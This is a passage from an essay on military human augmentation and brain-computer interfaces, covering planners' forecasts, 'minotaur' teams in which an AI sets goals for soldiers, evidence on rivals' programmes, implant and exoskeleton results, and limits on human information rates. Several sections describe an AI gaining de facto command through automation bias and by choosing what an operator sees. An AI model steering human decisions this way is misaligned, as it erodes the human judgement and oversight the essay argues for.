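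The British and German planners describe the same pressure across warfare, and attribute it to data, complexity and speed. Commanders receive more data than they can absorb. Events in one place can affect another almost immediately. Some missiles travel a mile in a second, and cyberattacks move faster still.

The planners wanted to keep people involved partly because they thought humans were unrivalled "for now" in general intelligence, so someone would have to step in when the unexpected happened. Their best example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode an automated warning system that had wrongly reported an American missile attack. The planners also feared that a war without bloodshed might be easier to start.

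Petrov's story is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, but not for connecting that person to the computer. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* asks what might have happened if an implant designed to speed up his decision had linked him to the system. He would have had more time to doubt the warning if the implant had only delivered it sooner, but he might not have doubted it at all if the implant had made the computer's conclusion feel like his own. Petrov was useful because he could disagree with the machine, and a proposal to upgrade someone in his position has to explain how it would preserve that ability.

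Emanuel and colleagues hoped a brain link would reduce the fog of war, but the British and German planners thought excess data was adding to it. A faster connection to the same brain would add to the excess unless something selected what to send. In practice an AI would make that selection, and by choosing what the operator sees, it would have considerable influence over what she decides.

Her employer could instead give her fewer drones and limit them to actions that can wait for her approval. But an enemy who accepts no such limits would act faster, so the case for augmentation depends heavily on what rivals do.

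### Minotaurs

Military writers often compare a mixed team of people and machines to a centaur, an image that the defence analyst Paul Scharre made popular. The human is the head and supplies the judgement, while the machines contribute speed, sensors and strength. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in many teams an AI will set the goals and people will carry them out. They compare these teams to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

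Their reason is that "AI heads are still better than robot bodies". Software can combine pictures from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to identify a tank, sometimes faster than any person could, but robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun. An army automating part of a team may therefore find it easier to replace the person who chooses the target than the person who carries the ammunition. Amazon's warehouses already work in roughly this way. Software stores goods wherever that saves time and directs workers to them through handheld devices, and the workers couldn't find the goods without it.

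An army could end up with this arrangement without deciding to put an AI in command. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. At first the AI only advises soldiers through a headset. But it has more information than they do, and once it has been right often enough, ignoring it starts to look reckless. Sparrow and Henschke expect soldiers to end up treating its advice as orders. They suspect that something similar has already happened with C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. A person must approve each target, but the approval adds little if that person almost never refuses.

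In stage 1 of her augmentation, the drone operator seems to be in charge because she can ignore the headset's suggestions. But if she always accepts them, the AI is effectively directing her, without surgery or merging. An army could therefore adopt minotaurs sooner and more cheaply than brain implants.

Sparrow and Henschke offer serious ethical arguments for letting AI give soldiers orders. Faster identification of targets could prevent soldiers from firing on their own side and give the enemy less time to shoot. One objection is that an AI might treat soldiers merely as means to an end. Another is that it can't take part in giving reasons, which distinguishes legitimate authority from arbitrary power. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human officers also send people to their deaths, often without explaining why, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They add that anyone who thinks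 it wrong for a machine to give a soldier orders will find it hard to defend letting a machine kill one.

The comparison with officers is only partly fair, because an officer can refuse an unlawful order and can be put on trial for giving one. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will make some human further up the chain of command responsible for the AI's decisions. Grieving parents could then blame that person, who might have known nothing about the decision.

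The argument for minotaurs also depends on robots remaining clumsy, so it is strongest on land and at sea. Sparrow and Henschke accept that machines operate much more easily in the air, because a drone doesn't have to climb stairs or handle objects. The drone operator isn't well suited to being the body of a minotaur, because the aircraft fills that role. An AI would still need ground crew to load and repair the aircraft, whereas the operator's contribution is her judgement. If the AI's judgement is better, an implant that transmits her commands faster doesn't give her employer a reason to keep her.

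### What exists and what people only claim

The clearest evidence about the 2030 forecast comes from Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), who helped to make it. In *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, they describe a monitoring system that American special operations forces have deployed, with 25 miniature sensors worn on the body. The sensors track heart rate and signs of stress and fatigue, and detect environmental threats. Giordano and DiEuliis call this an "essential first phase of cyborg integration", but it is a long way from a neural implant, because the system is entirely outside the body and only takes measurements.

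The next steps are still proposals. Giordano and DiEuliis suggest connecting the sensors to a device that stimulates the vagus nerve, which helps to regulate heart rate and stress. If the readings showed too much stress, the device would calm the soldier "without conscious intervention". Another device would stimulate the brain through the scalp when the soldier's concentration dropped. A third would inject antidotes after a chemical attack, and might later supply drugs that improve performance. This third device is very similar to the automatic drug pump that Clynes and Kline proposed for astronauts. The concentration device is a version of the drone operator's stage 3 that needs no surgery.

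With less than four years to go, the forecast looks too optimistic. A small trial with a few volunteers could still take place by 2030, especially if the army kept it secret. But Emanuel and colleagues predicted that specialised operators would be using implants in their work. The commercial implant available in China treats paralysis, and no public evidence suggests that pilots or drone operators are about to receive an implant.

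The Pentagon has also funded research into brain-computer interfaces that don't require surgery. In 2018 its research agency, DARPA, launched the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3) to develop a portable two-way interface for able-bodied service members. The following year DARPA chose six teams, whose approaches included ultrasound, light and magnetic fields. There is no public sign that N3 has led to equipment for troops.

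Monitoring soldiers' minds is a more immediate prospect than letting soldiers control weapons by thought. In *AI-powered military neurotech*, Sternstein (2026) describes rapid progress in tools that track and interpret troops' mental states, and reports scientists' concern that the military's access to neural data may soon outpace the safeguards. Monitoring tools differ in what they can reveal. A heart-rate sensor may suggest that a drone operator is exhausted, but it can't show whether she disagrees with her orders. A device that recorded her brain activity might one day come closer to showing that, and she would have good reason to ask who could see the results.

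The evidence on China is thinner than the confident language about it suggests. In *Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) write that Chinese military medical institutes and the genomics company BGI are "reportedly" pursuing gene editing, brain-computer interfaces and EEG monitoring for soldiers. The British and German planners say that an academy of the People's Liberation Army leads China's augmentation experiments. These claims are about research, and Davis and colleagues discuss enhanced Chinese units only in terms of what would follow if China succeeded in fielding them.

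China has a strong civilian industry in brain-computer interfaces, and Davis and colleagues argue that its policy of "civil-military fusion" quickly brings civilian discoveries to the army's attention. That is plausible, but civilian implants, such as one that helps a paralysed patient grasp a cup, are not evidence that soldiers have them.

Davis and colleagues also mention a reported Russian project to develop a brain chip. They think Russia's economic problems and declining science make it unlikely to lead in such technology. They take Vladimir Putin's public remarks about genetically engineered soldiers as a sign that he sees the danger and may prefer international rules.

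### Would rivals augment anyway?

The two generals who introduced the British and German study wrote that potential adversaries would not follow the same ethical and legal rules and were "already developing human augmentation capabilities". Davis and colleagues conclude that the United States must move quickly, because "delay is decline". They want the White House to lead a national augmentation programme, with more money for neural interfaces, exoskeletons and gene therapies.

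Emanuel and colleagues were more careful. Many members of their group also believed that rivals would attempt what Americans would not, but they acknowledged that this belief ultimately rested on anecdotes about individual scientists, and that the attitudes of adversaries "have never been verified". The group found survey data of sufficient quality only for the United States, so it recommended a global survey. In the American data, a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of 4,726 people, 69 per cent said that brain chips to improve healthy people's concentration would worry them.

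Even a survey might not settle the matter. Emanuel and colleagues pointed out that a rival government might control the answers, and that governments don't always do what their citizens want. Some members had also studied the Chinese state's deep involvement in science and its statements that its values differ from Western ones. This is some reason for concern, but it doesn't establish that China plans to put implants in its soldiers.

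The best-known anecdote is about He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of human embryos. His stated aim was to protect babies from HIV. The government condemned him, and he went to prison for three years. Davis and colleagues see the case as evidence of China's readiness to push boundaries. It did reveal poor oversight, but it gives little reason to think that the state approved of his work, let alone that it wanted to use gene editing on its army.

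Better evidence may exist in secret, but advisers are still publicly asking for ways to collect it. Giordano and Schmidle (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, call for a dedicated intelligence programme to monitor neurotechnology in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They are sure that adversaries are working on ways to influence how people think, but they say that most such activity now works indirectly, through news and social media, which requires no implants.

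Even if a rival augments its soldiers, it doesn't follow that everyone else should. The UK's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (2021) compared augmentation with cyberwarfare, where those who use the technology have an advantage over "those that cannot or will not". Its example was the SolarWinds hack of American government departments, which US agencies blamed on Russian intelligence. But the lesson for the victims of that hack was to protect their networks. There has been no comparable attack by augmented soldiers, and the best defence against one might be to jam their devices.

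A country could fall behind in augmentation and still keep up militarily. Davis and colleagues say that rivals might respond to American augmentation with weapons that disable electronics or disrupt neural interfaces, or by relying more on autonomous systems. They also note that a soldier who depends on an exoskeleton may be worse off than an unaided one when the battery runs out.

An arms race could also start by mistake. Davis and colleagues describe a "security dilemma" in which each side enhances its soldiers because it fears the other will, and so confirms the other's fears. They say arms control would be difficult because it is hard to check what a state does to its soldiers in laboratories. The same secrecy makes it easy to overestimate a rival, and urging everyone to hurry makes the problem worse. The public evidence supports finding out what rivals are doing, developing defences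 and continuing research, but it doesn't support giving healthy soldiers brain implants because a rival might.

In December 2020, France's defence ethics committee published an opinion that accepted research into augmentation, partly so that French forces wouldn't fall behind. But it ruled out genetic modification, cognitive augmentation that would impair a soldier's free will in combat, and any augmentation likely to interfere with a soldier's return to civilian life. Davis and colleagues propose that allies agree to ban inheritable gene edits and enhancement without consent. The French limits go further, because they would exclude some augmentations even if the soldier agreed to them.

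The French limits would probably permit the drone operator's headset at stage 1. The implant at stage 2 would depend largely on whether surgeons could remove it safely when she left the military, which Emanuel and colleagues said nobody knew. Replacing brain tissue at stage 4 would be very hard to reconcile with a return to civilian life. Stage 3 is the hardest to assess. A device that only kept her awake might restrict her judgement no more than coffee does, but one that also selected which screens she should watch would be making part of the decision for her.

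## What can implants, prosthetics and exoskeletons do now?

The best devices restore part of an ability lost to injury or disease. A few paralysed people now use brain implants for much of the day to talk, write and work. Devices that send signals into the brain are much cruder. Some exoskeletons make walking slightly easier for healthy people, while others make it harder.

Most of the figures come from very few people. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of only 67 people who received implants in long-term clinical trials between 1998 and 2023. Companies have added dozens since then, but a record often comes from one well-supported user, and the next patient may do much worse.

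### Speech

The most impressive results come from a man with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. When he joined the trial at 45, he could move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but he relied on expert interpreters to make his speech understood. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he then used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job.

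The system detects his attempts to speak. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make, and language models then find the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out.

In daily use he averaged 56 words per minute. In prompted tests, he read sentences aloud at about 31 words per minute with more than 99 per cent accuracy. He later switched to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. This raised his speed in prompted tests to about 50 words per minute and lowered his accuracy to 96.5 per cent.

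Accuracy was lower again when he chose his own words. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13 per cent himself and marked 26 per cent as mostly correct, which left about 8 per cent wrong. Some of the "mostly correct" sentences were odd, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". But Card and colleagues had asked him to rate strictly, and he often ran several sentences together, which gave the decoder more chances to make a mistake.

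This was a large improvement for him. He had managed 6.8 words per minute through an interpreter and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. But the implant is still far slower than ordinary conversation, which *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts at 160 words per minute. The software also typically takes nearly two seconds to finalize the text of a sentence. A healthy person would do much better talking to a computer through a microphone.

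Speed has hardly changed since 2023, when one team reported 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and another reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the faster system had a median word error rate of 25 per cent. Progress since then has been in accuracy and in letting someone use the system at home for months without a researcher present.

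Decoding speech that a person only imagines is at an earlier stage. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford system that decoded inner speech from implanted electrodes with reasonable accuracy, but only after the participant had silently thought a passphrase. Neuralink is also running a speech trial. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the implant has produced audible words in the voice a patient had before becoming ill, but peer-reviewed results have not yet been published.

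### Typing and moving a cursor

Paralysed people can also type by trying to move their fingers. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with two participants. Software distinguished 30 attempted movements, three for each finger, and matched them to the keys of an ordinary keyboard. A man with a spinal cord injury typed 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. The other participant, who had ALS, typed 47 characters per minute (Nature Asia, 2026). Healthy people type about 36 words per minute on a phone.

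The faster typist had started at 30 to 40 characters per minute. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* attributes his improvement to practice, because the decoder's design did not change and its accuracy remained stable while he sped up. This suggests that people can learn to use an implant as they learn an instrument, so a trial lasting a few weeks may underestimate what a device can do.

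Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed with accuracy. In 2017 a Stanford team tested three people with implants, and the best of them reached 3.7. The man in the trial by Card and colleagues averaged 2.9 on a grid of small squares, even though his electrodes were in an area better known for speech. With an eye tracker, he scored 0.8 on the same grid. With larger squares he did better with the eye tracker, scoring 2.6 compared with 1.7 with the implant, and he continued to use his eyes to operate the system's menus.

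Neuralink claims much higher scores. Its implant has more than 1,000 electrodes on thin, flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relays the company's own figures, says that several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, which is what healthy people average with a mouse. One participant exceeded 10 in his first week. Others typed at up to 40 words per minute by assigning letters to imagined finger movements.

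If those figures hold up, they are the closest any brain implant has come to exceeding normal human performance. But no outside scientists have reviewed them, and they compare Neuralink's best users with an average person, whom a keen video game player would probably beat too. Nobody has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's control of a cursor.

The drone operator at stage 2, whose implant would read commands from her motor cortex, would undergo brain surgery to get, at best, roughly the control that her hands already give her. The strongest reason to want the implant is that her hands are busy with something else, and even then her employer should first try voice control, eye tracking and a foot pedal.

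Cursor control can also operate physical devices. In July 2026 Neuralink showed participants driving powered wheelchairs along corridors and outdoor paths. According to El Español's *Elon Musk logra un gran hito* (2026), they moved a cursor over live video from a camera on the chair, up to go forwards and down to reverse. If the user's concentration lapsed, the cursor drifted back to the centre and the chair slowed to a stop. This is a sensible safety feature for a wheelchair but would make a drone less useful.

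### Who has an implant, and what regulators have approved

Neuralink had 21 participants in its trials at the end of January 2026 and 26 at the end of June. By November it claimed more than 30. The trials cover the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In November the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last. The implant remains experimental.

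Synchron, a rival, avoids opening the skull. Its device, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes. Doctors thread it through a vein in the neck until it sits in a large vein beside the motor cortex, and a lead connects it to a unit under the skin of the chest. Jain and colleagues say that the FDA gave the Stentrode "Breakthrough" status in 2020, which speeds up review but does not permit sales. Synchron implanted the device in four people with ALS in its first trial, then in six people in an early American trial.

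The operation is easier, but the signal is weaker because the electrodes sit inside a blood vessel and there are few of them. The first two users typed at roughly 14 and 20 characters per minute, using an eye tracker to move the cursor and the implant only to click. The implant may still be worthwhile for someone who can't move at all and doesn't want brain surgery.

China's regulator has approved NEO, the implant that drives a glove, whereas the United States has approved no implanted interface for paralysis. But this is weak evidence of which country has the most capable device, since driving a glove is much simpler than decoding speech.

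Other Chinese teams are working on more ambitious implants. In March 2025 surgeons in Shanghai implanted a device with flexible electrodes, from the company StairMed, in a man who had lost all four limbs. He learned to play chess and racing games on a computer. By then a Beijing group had placed its Beinao-1 implant, which rests on the surface of the brain, in three patients. These are small early trials, comparable with Western work at the same stage.

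### Why is it harder to write to the brain?

Technology for putting information into the brain is much less advanced than technology for getting it out. Most of the more ambitious proposals for merging, from shared perception to instant knowledge, depend on putting information in.

Creating a perception is difficult partly because an implant has only a few hundred contacts, or perhaps a thousand, while the human cortex has billions of neurons. Reading brain activity is limited by the same shortage, but a decoder can work from a sample because many neurons in the motor cortex carry related information about the same movement. A language model can also fill in a word that the electrodes only half captured. Neither helps with creating a perception, because the brain receives only what the contacts deliver.

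The contacts are also imprecise. A pulse of current spreads through the surrounding tissue and can set off fibres from cells some distance away, so it activates a scattered group of neurons at nearly the same moment. In natural activity, particular neurons fire in a particular order. A weaker current activates fewer cells, but engineers still can't choose which ones.

Even with perfect electrode contacts, researchers would often not know what signals to write into the nervous system. To train a decoder, they can ask someone to attempt a known sentence a few hundred times and let software find the matching pattern of activity, without understanding why it matches. Examples for writing are harder to collect, because researchers usually have to stimulate through one contact, ask the person what it felt like, and move on to the next.

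Cochlear implants succeed largely because the inner ear sorts sound by pitch along its length, so engineers know roughly where to send each frequency. Most of the brain has no such simple map, and no one knows where to stimulate it to convey an idea such as "the second vehicle looks suspicious".

#### Touch

Producing a sense of touch is the most developed use of implants that stimulate the cortex. Electrical pulses to the area that represents the hand can make a paralysed person feel pressure or tingling in their fingers. In a University of Pittsburgh study reported in 2021, a man with tetraplegia used his implant to control a robotic arm while sensors in the robot's hand triggered these sensations. His median time to pick up and move objects was 20.9 seconds without the feedback and 10.2 seconds with it. An able-bodied person does such tasks in a few seconds.

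Brain stimulation can keep producing sensations of touch for years. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received stimulation for 2 to 10 years, with more than 170 million pulses in total. The current needed to produce a sensation rose slowly, but the person stimulated for longest could still feel touch after a decade. On 53 occasions, a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped. Most lasted under 10 seconds, the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes, and none was painful. But the sessions were short and supervised, with limits on the current. They don't show that stimulation would be safe all day or in another part of the brain.

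#### Sight

Artificial vision works best when the device can use what remains of the eye. Surgeons place PRIMA, a chip two millimetres across with 378 pixels, under the retina of people who have lost central vision to macular degeneration. A pair of glasses with a camera projects images onto the chip in near-infrared light. In a European trial of 38 people, 32 returned for testing after a year, and 26 of them could read meaningfully more letters on an eye chart than before. They often had to magnify the text, and their sight remained far below normal.

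Electrodes in the visual cortex could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work, but the results are cruder. Stimulating the cortex produces spots of light called phosphenes. In Spain, a woman who had been blind for 16 years had an array of 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months and learned to recognise some letters and simple shapes from patterns of these spots. This is far from the enhanced eye that *Cyborg Soldier 2050* imagined.

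#### Memory

No device can write a chosen memory into the brain, but researchers have used electrical stimulation to help people remember what they study. In one American study, 25 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate their seizures, studied lists of words on a screen. Software estimated from their brain activity when they were likely to forget a word, and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe at those moments. Participants recalled about 15 per cent more words, in relative terms, than without stimulation. The study could not show whether a person with a healthy memory would benefit.

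The most useful closed-loop devices also work by changing the brain's state. In Parkinson's disease, an implant can detect an abnormal rhythm deep in the brain and adjust its stimulation in response. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, this can steady symptoms while reducing side effects. The device doesn't have to convey information to the brain, so it matters less that the neural code is unknown.

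For the same reason, the drone operator's attention implant at stage 3 is more plausible than a link that puts a map of the battlefield into her head. The implant would still need a reliable sign that her attention was drifting and a stimulus that restored it without impairing something else. Her doctors would also be working on a brain that already functions, which is easier to harm and harder to improve than an impaired one. No implant that writes to the brain has been shown to take a healthy person beyond the normal human range.

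### Artificial limbs

A prosthetic limb can respond to its user's intentions without a brain implant. After an amputation, the nerves that once controlled the limb still carry commands, and the remaining muscles still contract. Sensors on the skin or in the muscles can detect those contractions, and their signals can control a motor. Electrodes around the nerves can send signals the other way, so that pressure on an artificial finger feels as though it comes from the missing one.

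Surgery can improve both control of a prosthetic limb and feedback from it. Muscles normally work in pairs. When one contracts, the other stretches, which lets the brain sense where the joint is. A standard amputation breaks this connection. Surgeons working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have reconnected the pairs inside the stump. A 2024 study compared seven people who had this operation below the knee with seven who had a conventional amputation, all using the same kind of powered ankle. Those with reconnected muscles had a top walking speed 41 per cent higher than the others, about the same as people with both legs.

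That result brings one measure, walking speed, up to the normal range but not past it. Artificial hands have further to go, because a hand has many more joints and depends heavily on touch. Motors can be stronger than muscles, but the limb has to attach to a living body, and a powerful grip is of limited use if the user can't tell how hard she is squeezing. She also needs an operation, risks skin problems or infection where the device meets her body, and must keep the battery charged, so a healthy person has no reason to replace an arm with a prosthetic.

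### Exoskeletons

Exoskeletons are the only devices here that have improved the performance of healthy people in controlled tests, and they need no surgery. The improvement depends heavily on the design. Kim and colleagues (2019) built a five-kilogram soft suit with a motor and battery at the waist and cables that help extend the hips. Healthy volunteers used 9.3 per cent less energy walking on a treadmill with the suit than without it, and 4 per cent less when running.

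An earlier rigid exoskeleton had the opposite effect. Gregorczyk and colleagues (2010) had nine American soldiers walk on a treadmill carrying loads of up to 55 kilograms. The frame was supposed to take some of the weight, but the soldiers consumed about 60 per cent more oxygen, relative to their body mass, when they wore it. Weight on the legs is particularly tiring because the wearer has to swing it forward with every step. A rigid frame can also resist the small movements that keep people balanced, so their muscles work against it.

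Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation*, by the British Army surgeons Kirsty Milne and Neil Eisenstein, cites both experiments and finds the wider evidence unconvincing. Some researchers measure oxygen use, others muscle activity or how hard the work feels, so devices are difficult to compare. A machine that helps with lifting can also make walking worse. That could be acceptable in a warehouse, where a worker may lift in one place all day, but a soldier has to lift something and then carry it.

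Power is the other unsolved problem. Many good laboratory results come from machines connected to an external supply by a cable. A battery carried by the wearer adds weight, which takes more power to move, and a bigger battery lasts longer but weighs more. Milne and Eisenstein therefore expect the gains to shrink considerably outside the laboratory. Kim's suit shows that a portable system can still give a net benefit, but its 9 per cent saving was measured on a treadmill, in much easier conditions than a soldier's three-day march through mud.

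Milne and Eisenstein also ask why an army would choose augmentation when it could use a vehicle, train its soldiers better or give them less to carry. That seems the right comparison, because an exoskeleton has to beat the cheapest alternative, not just an unaided soldier with a heavy pack. Its great advantage over an implant is that a user who dislikes it can take it off.

### What an implant costs its user

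The longest safety record for electrodes inside the brain comes from BrainGate, the American research programme behind the typing and speech trials. Xing and colleagues report that between 2004 and 2021 it followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days. The device caused 68 adverse events, about one for every 180 days of use. Six were serious. Roughly half of the 68 were skin problems, mostly around the connector that passes through the scalp. No one developed an infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment.

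This is reassuring for a paralysed person who could regain speech. But fourteen people are too few to reveal rare but serious harms, and the operation can cause bleeding, a stroke or a seizure. Two BrainGate participants with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when they had missed their preventive medication. Another had a blood clot in the lung while off blood thinners. All three recovered, but a healthy volunteer would take these risks for far less benefit.

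The risks depend on where the electrodes are placed. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives rates of 1 to 3 per cent for infection and up to 4 per cent for bleeding that causes symptoms when electrodes are placed under the skull's lining, on the surface of the brain. Scans of the four people in the first Stentrode trial showed no blocked veins after a year, but the participants had to take drugs to prevent clots throughout, and nobody knows what condition the vein will be in after 10 years.

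#### Losing the signal

An implant can also stop working well without making its user ill. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, many of the threads pulled out of the brain, leaving only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes working. In the second patient, 39 per cent worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh could still control a cursor because engineers changed the software to get more out of the remaining signal. Neuralink says it then corrected the problem and that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

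The older, rigid arrays have held up better in some people. In the speech trial, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array could still detect nerve cells firing after 19 months. But the brain reacts to any electrode as a foreign object. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes how scar tissue can build up around it and weaken the signal. The electrodes also deteriorate. Researchers examined 10 arrays that had spent between two and a half and six years in the brains of three people, and found damage to their coatings, insulation and tips.

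Even a working implant needs regular adjustment, because the signals shift from day to day. Card and colleagues cut the time needed to regain cursor control each morning to less than a minute, but carers still spent about 20 minutes setting up the equipment, which included a cart of computers too bulky to leave the house. Neuralink's implant is wireless and needs no cart. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company has moved a decoder from one participant to another with 99 per cent of it unchanged, which could eventually shorten setup for new users.

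Electrodes on the surface of the brain record signals that are less detailed but more stable. One person with ALS used six spoken commands to control a computer for three months without recalibration, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. Six commands are enough to call for help or choose from a menu, but not to hold a conversation.

#### Taking it out

Removal is the stage of implant use that researchers know least about. Brain tissue can stick to a device over the years, and *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* warns that pulling the device free may tear the tissue or cause bleeding. Surgeons have removed arrays from several people but have no agreed procedure for doing it. Leaving in an implant that no longer works avoids the operation, though it may complicate later scans and takes up space that a better device might need.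 Surgeons can often take the hardware out, but nobody can promise to return the brain to its earlier condition, which partly answers the question that *Cyborg Soldier 2050* left open in 2019.

Users may also lose an ability they have come to depend on. In Utrecht, a woman with late-stage ALS used a surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. She used it less after about the sixth year. Seven and a half years after the operation, she stopped because she could no longer control it reliably, although engineers found nothing wrong with the device.

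## Could an augmented person keep pace with AI?

No implant yet makes a healthy person faster at anything, but devices improve, so it is fairer to ask what a much better one could do. Musk's hope of keeping up with AI depends on the idea that people think quickly but communicate slowly. If he is right, a faster link would let people use more of the ability they already have.

The technologist Trent McConaghy proposes competing with superintelligence by accelerating brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). He calls the proposal "bci/acc" and discusses his essay on it in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. According to an unsigned set of slides on the proposal, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the silicon part of a person would at first be much weaker than the brain because the link between them is slow. As the link speeds up, the silicon would catch up with the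 brain and then far outgrow it, but "it's all still you".

A faster link between brain and computer might not help a person keep pace with AI, because the link might not be what slows people down. Or the computer, rather than the brain, might end up doing nearly all the work.

### How much information is in a choice?

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one option out of 32 takes five bits, because five yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. A BCI sometimes picks the wrong option, so researchers use a formula that allows for errors:

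B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

Here B is the number of bits per selection, N is the number of options, and P is the probability that the device picks the one the user meant. The first term, log₂ N, is the number of bits a selection would carry if the device made no mistakes. The other two terms are negative and account for the information lost to mistakes.

Suppose the drone operator's stage 2 implant offers 32 commands and gets 95 per cent of her selections right. The first term is log₂ 32, or 5. The second is 0.95 × log₂ 0.95, or about −0.07, and the third is 0.05 × log₂(0.05/31), or about −0.46. They add up to about 4.5 bits per selection, so at 1.5 selections a second she sends about 6.7 bits a second.

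Adding commands yields diminishing returns. With 1,024 commands at the same accuracy, each selection would carry about 9.2 bits, only double the information for 32 times as many options. Accuracy would probably also fall, because the decoder would have to distinguish more similar brain signals. At 80 per cent accuracy, each selection from the original 32 commands carries only 3.3 bits.

The formula assumes that every option is equally likely, which isn't true of language. Anyone who has read "the operator steered the dro" can guess the next letter, so typing it adds very little information. Figures in bits per second are therefore easy to misread. In 2021 researchers decoded a paralysed man's imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, which is also 1.5 selections a second. That comes to only 1.5 bits a second when the calculation allows for the predictability of English.

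### Do people really run at 10 bits a second?

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, whatever the person is doing.

Zheng and Meister's simplest case is an expert typist who manages 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. Each character of English carries only about one bit of information, so she produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard she hits the keys because it doesn't affect the text. They also note that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random letters, which suggests that they rely on the predictability of language.

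To check whether finger movement limits the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which competitors memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, before making any turns. Memory champions reach similar rates. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second, and the record for binary digits is about 5 bits a second.

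Their full list runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second. Some of that spread probably comes from different ways of counting. Listeners can keep up with speakers, yet the list gives 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages. "About 10" is therefore a rough figure, but nothing on the list comes near a thousand.

The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, a type of light-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second. The six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Only about one bit in a hundred million affects what the person does, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained why. Part of the reason seems to be that the brain processes sights and sounds in parallel but follows only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves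 one after another.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through Neuralink at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could "just use a telephone". Many people feel that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express, which Zheng and Meister call "the Musk illusion". A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though she could do them all at once.

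#### What critics answer

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that describing such movement takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, described 10 times a second. Angle works for Paradromics, which makes high-bandwidth implants, so he has an interest in the answer, but his arithmetic is right.

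A link to the unconscious control of movement could make a prosthetic arm far more natural to use. It would help less with a drone, which already keeps itself level. It also doesn't do much for Musk's argument, because people fear losing to AI at conscious tasks, and Sauerbrei found the case "pretty airtight" for those.

Angle also points out that a slow output can require very detailed recording. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few characters long. Similarly, a decoder may need thousands of electrodes to work out reliably which of 32 commands someone intends. This is a good reason to build better implants for paralysed people, who could approach the normal rate of communication, but it is no reason to expect that anyone would exceed that rate.

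Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a more important doubt. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang treats this as an open question but expects diminishing returns, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed, and its rhythms are much the same in mammals with brains of very different sizes.

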